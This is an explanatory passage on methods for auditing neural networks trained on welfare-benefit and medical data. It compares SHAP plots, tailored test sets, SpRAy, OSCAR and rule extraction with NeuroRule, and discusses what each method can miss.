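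Steging and colleagues also drew a SHAP summary plot. It showed that the original network used all 32 facts, and that the facts belonging to issues 3 and 5 had more impact after retraining. This agrees with the test results, but only the test results showed that these facts should have had longer bars in the original plot. A fact that belongs to a complicated issue may have a short bar even in a perfect network, because other facts often settle the issue.

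Tailored data still had an advantage when the data were poor, and the advantage was largest for small training sets. It also held unless all the facts were missing. When the researchers reversed some of the facts, tailored data gave better results on the ordinary test as long as fewer than about 30 percent were reversed.

Steging and colleagues concede that anyone who knows the complete rule would do better to apply it directly than to train a network. The method is more useful to someone who knows only part of the rule, but that person would have trouble building the test sets, a problem the experiments avoided. In a test set for one condition, all the other conditions must hold. Someone who knows only that distance should matter can't invent such applications without asking the benefits office to decide them.

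### What each approach can miss

For the network that ignored distance and patient type, a method like SpRAy could group welfare applicants by their SHAP values. It might separate applicants refused for their savings from those refused for missed contributions. It would find no group refused because of distance, and the chart would not show that this group was missing. This kind of search relies on patterns in the model's behavior, and a condition the model ignores may not produce a pattern.

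Comparing the network with a reference, as OSCAR does, could reveal the gap, because a network trained on enough type B data would give distance more weight. But making type B data requires knowing the conditions.

Tests have the opposite weakness of missing shortcuts that their writer didn't think of. An expert writing tests for recognising aeroplanes would probably vary the type of aircraft, the angle and the weather, but not how the software fills the borders of the picture, because that has nothing to do with aeroplanes. SpRAy found the padding even though nobody had thought to look for it.

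A test can still catch a flaw that its author did not foresee if the flaw affects some of the test cases. The age-gender set for the welfare benefit covers ages from 0 to 100, so it would expose a network that refused everyone over 89, as one of the rules learned by CN2 did. Testing only ages near the two thresholds would miss this flaw. For distorted conditions, tests have a clear advantage over searches, because a wrong threshold produces wrong answers but may produce ordinary attributions.

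The approaches also work well in sequence. After their maps drew attention to the tag and the padding, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested each suspicion by removing the tag and changing the padding.

### Extracting the rules from a network

An auditor could also try to turn the whole network into readable rules, instead of searching attributions or testing conditions one by one. Rule extraction learns these rules from the network's outputs so that they describe the network, whereas CN2 learned its rules for the welfare benefit from decided cases.

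*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) does this with simulated evolution. The program starts with 100 sets of if-then rules. In each of 200 generations, it combines and randomly alters them, favouring those that agree most often with the network. A rule can compare a feature with a threshold or with another feature, and can join several comparisons with "and". It could therefore express behaviour that a SHAP summary bar cannot show, such as a network accepting women from age 45 or treating in-patients and out-patients differently.

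The researchers tested NeuroRule on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data. When agreement with the network was the only goal, the rule sets contained between 39 and 197 comparisons on average, too many for most people to check. When short rule sets were also a goal, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 14, with little loss of accuracy and sometimes a gain.

It is less clear whether such short rules describe the network. In one experiment, the network learned from the middle 80 percent of the breast cancer data. It was always right on new cases from this range, and the short rules were right on 94.7 percent of them, so the two disagreed on 5.3 percent. On the unusual cases outside the range, the network's accuracy fell to 75.9 percent, but the rules scored 92.5 percent. Kodavanti and colleagues see this as a strength, because the rules seem to capture general principles. It is a strength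 if the rules will replace the network, but it is a serious problem for an auditor, because the rules must have disagreed with the network on at least 16.6 percent of these cases, and a reader of the rules would not learn that the network handled them badly.

Favouring short rules could also make a network seem to have missed a condition that it learned. In Bench-Capon's type A data, the patient-distance condition alone decides about six cases in 2,400. If an extraction program dropped this condition from its description of a perfect network, the description would be several comparisons shorter and agreement would fall by only a quarter of a percent.

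If the training data are not available, NeuroRule can generate random inputs and record the network's answers. Accuracy on ordinary cases fell by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points when it used this method. The loss could be far larger for the welfare benefit, because only about 0.3 percent of applicants meet all six conditions when each feature varies at random over its full range. The single rule "refuse everyone" would therefore give the same answer as a perfect network about 99.7 percent of the time.

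An auditor who notices that distance is missing from the extracted rules should therefore change the distance for an approved applicant and see whether the network's answer changes. But she will notice the omission only if she already expects distance to matter.
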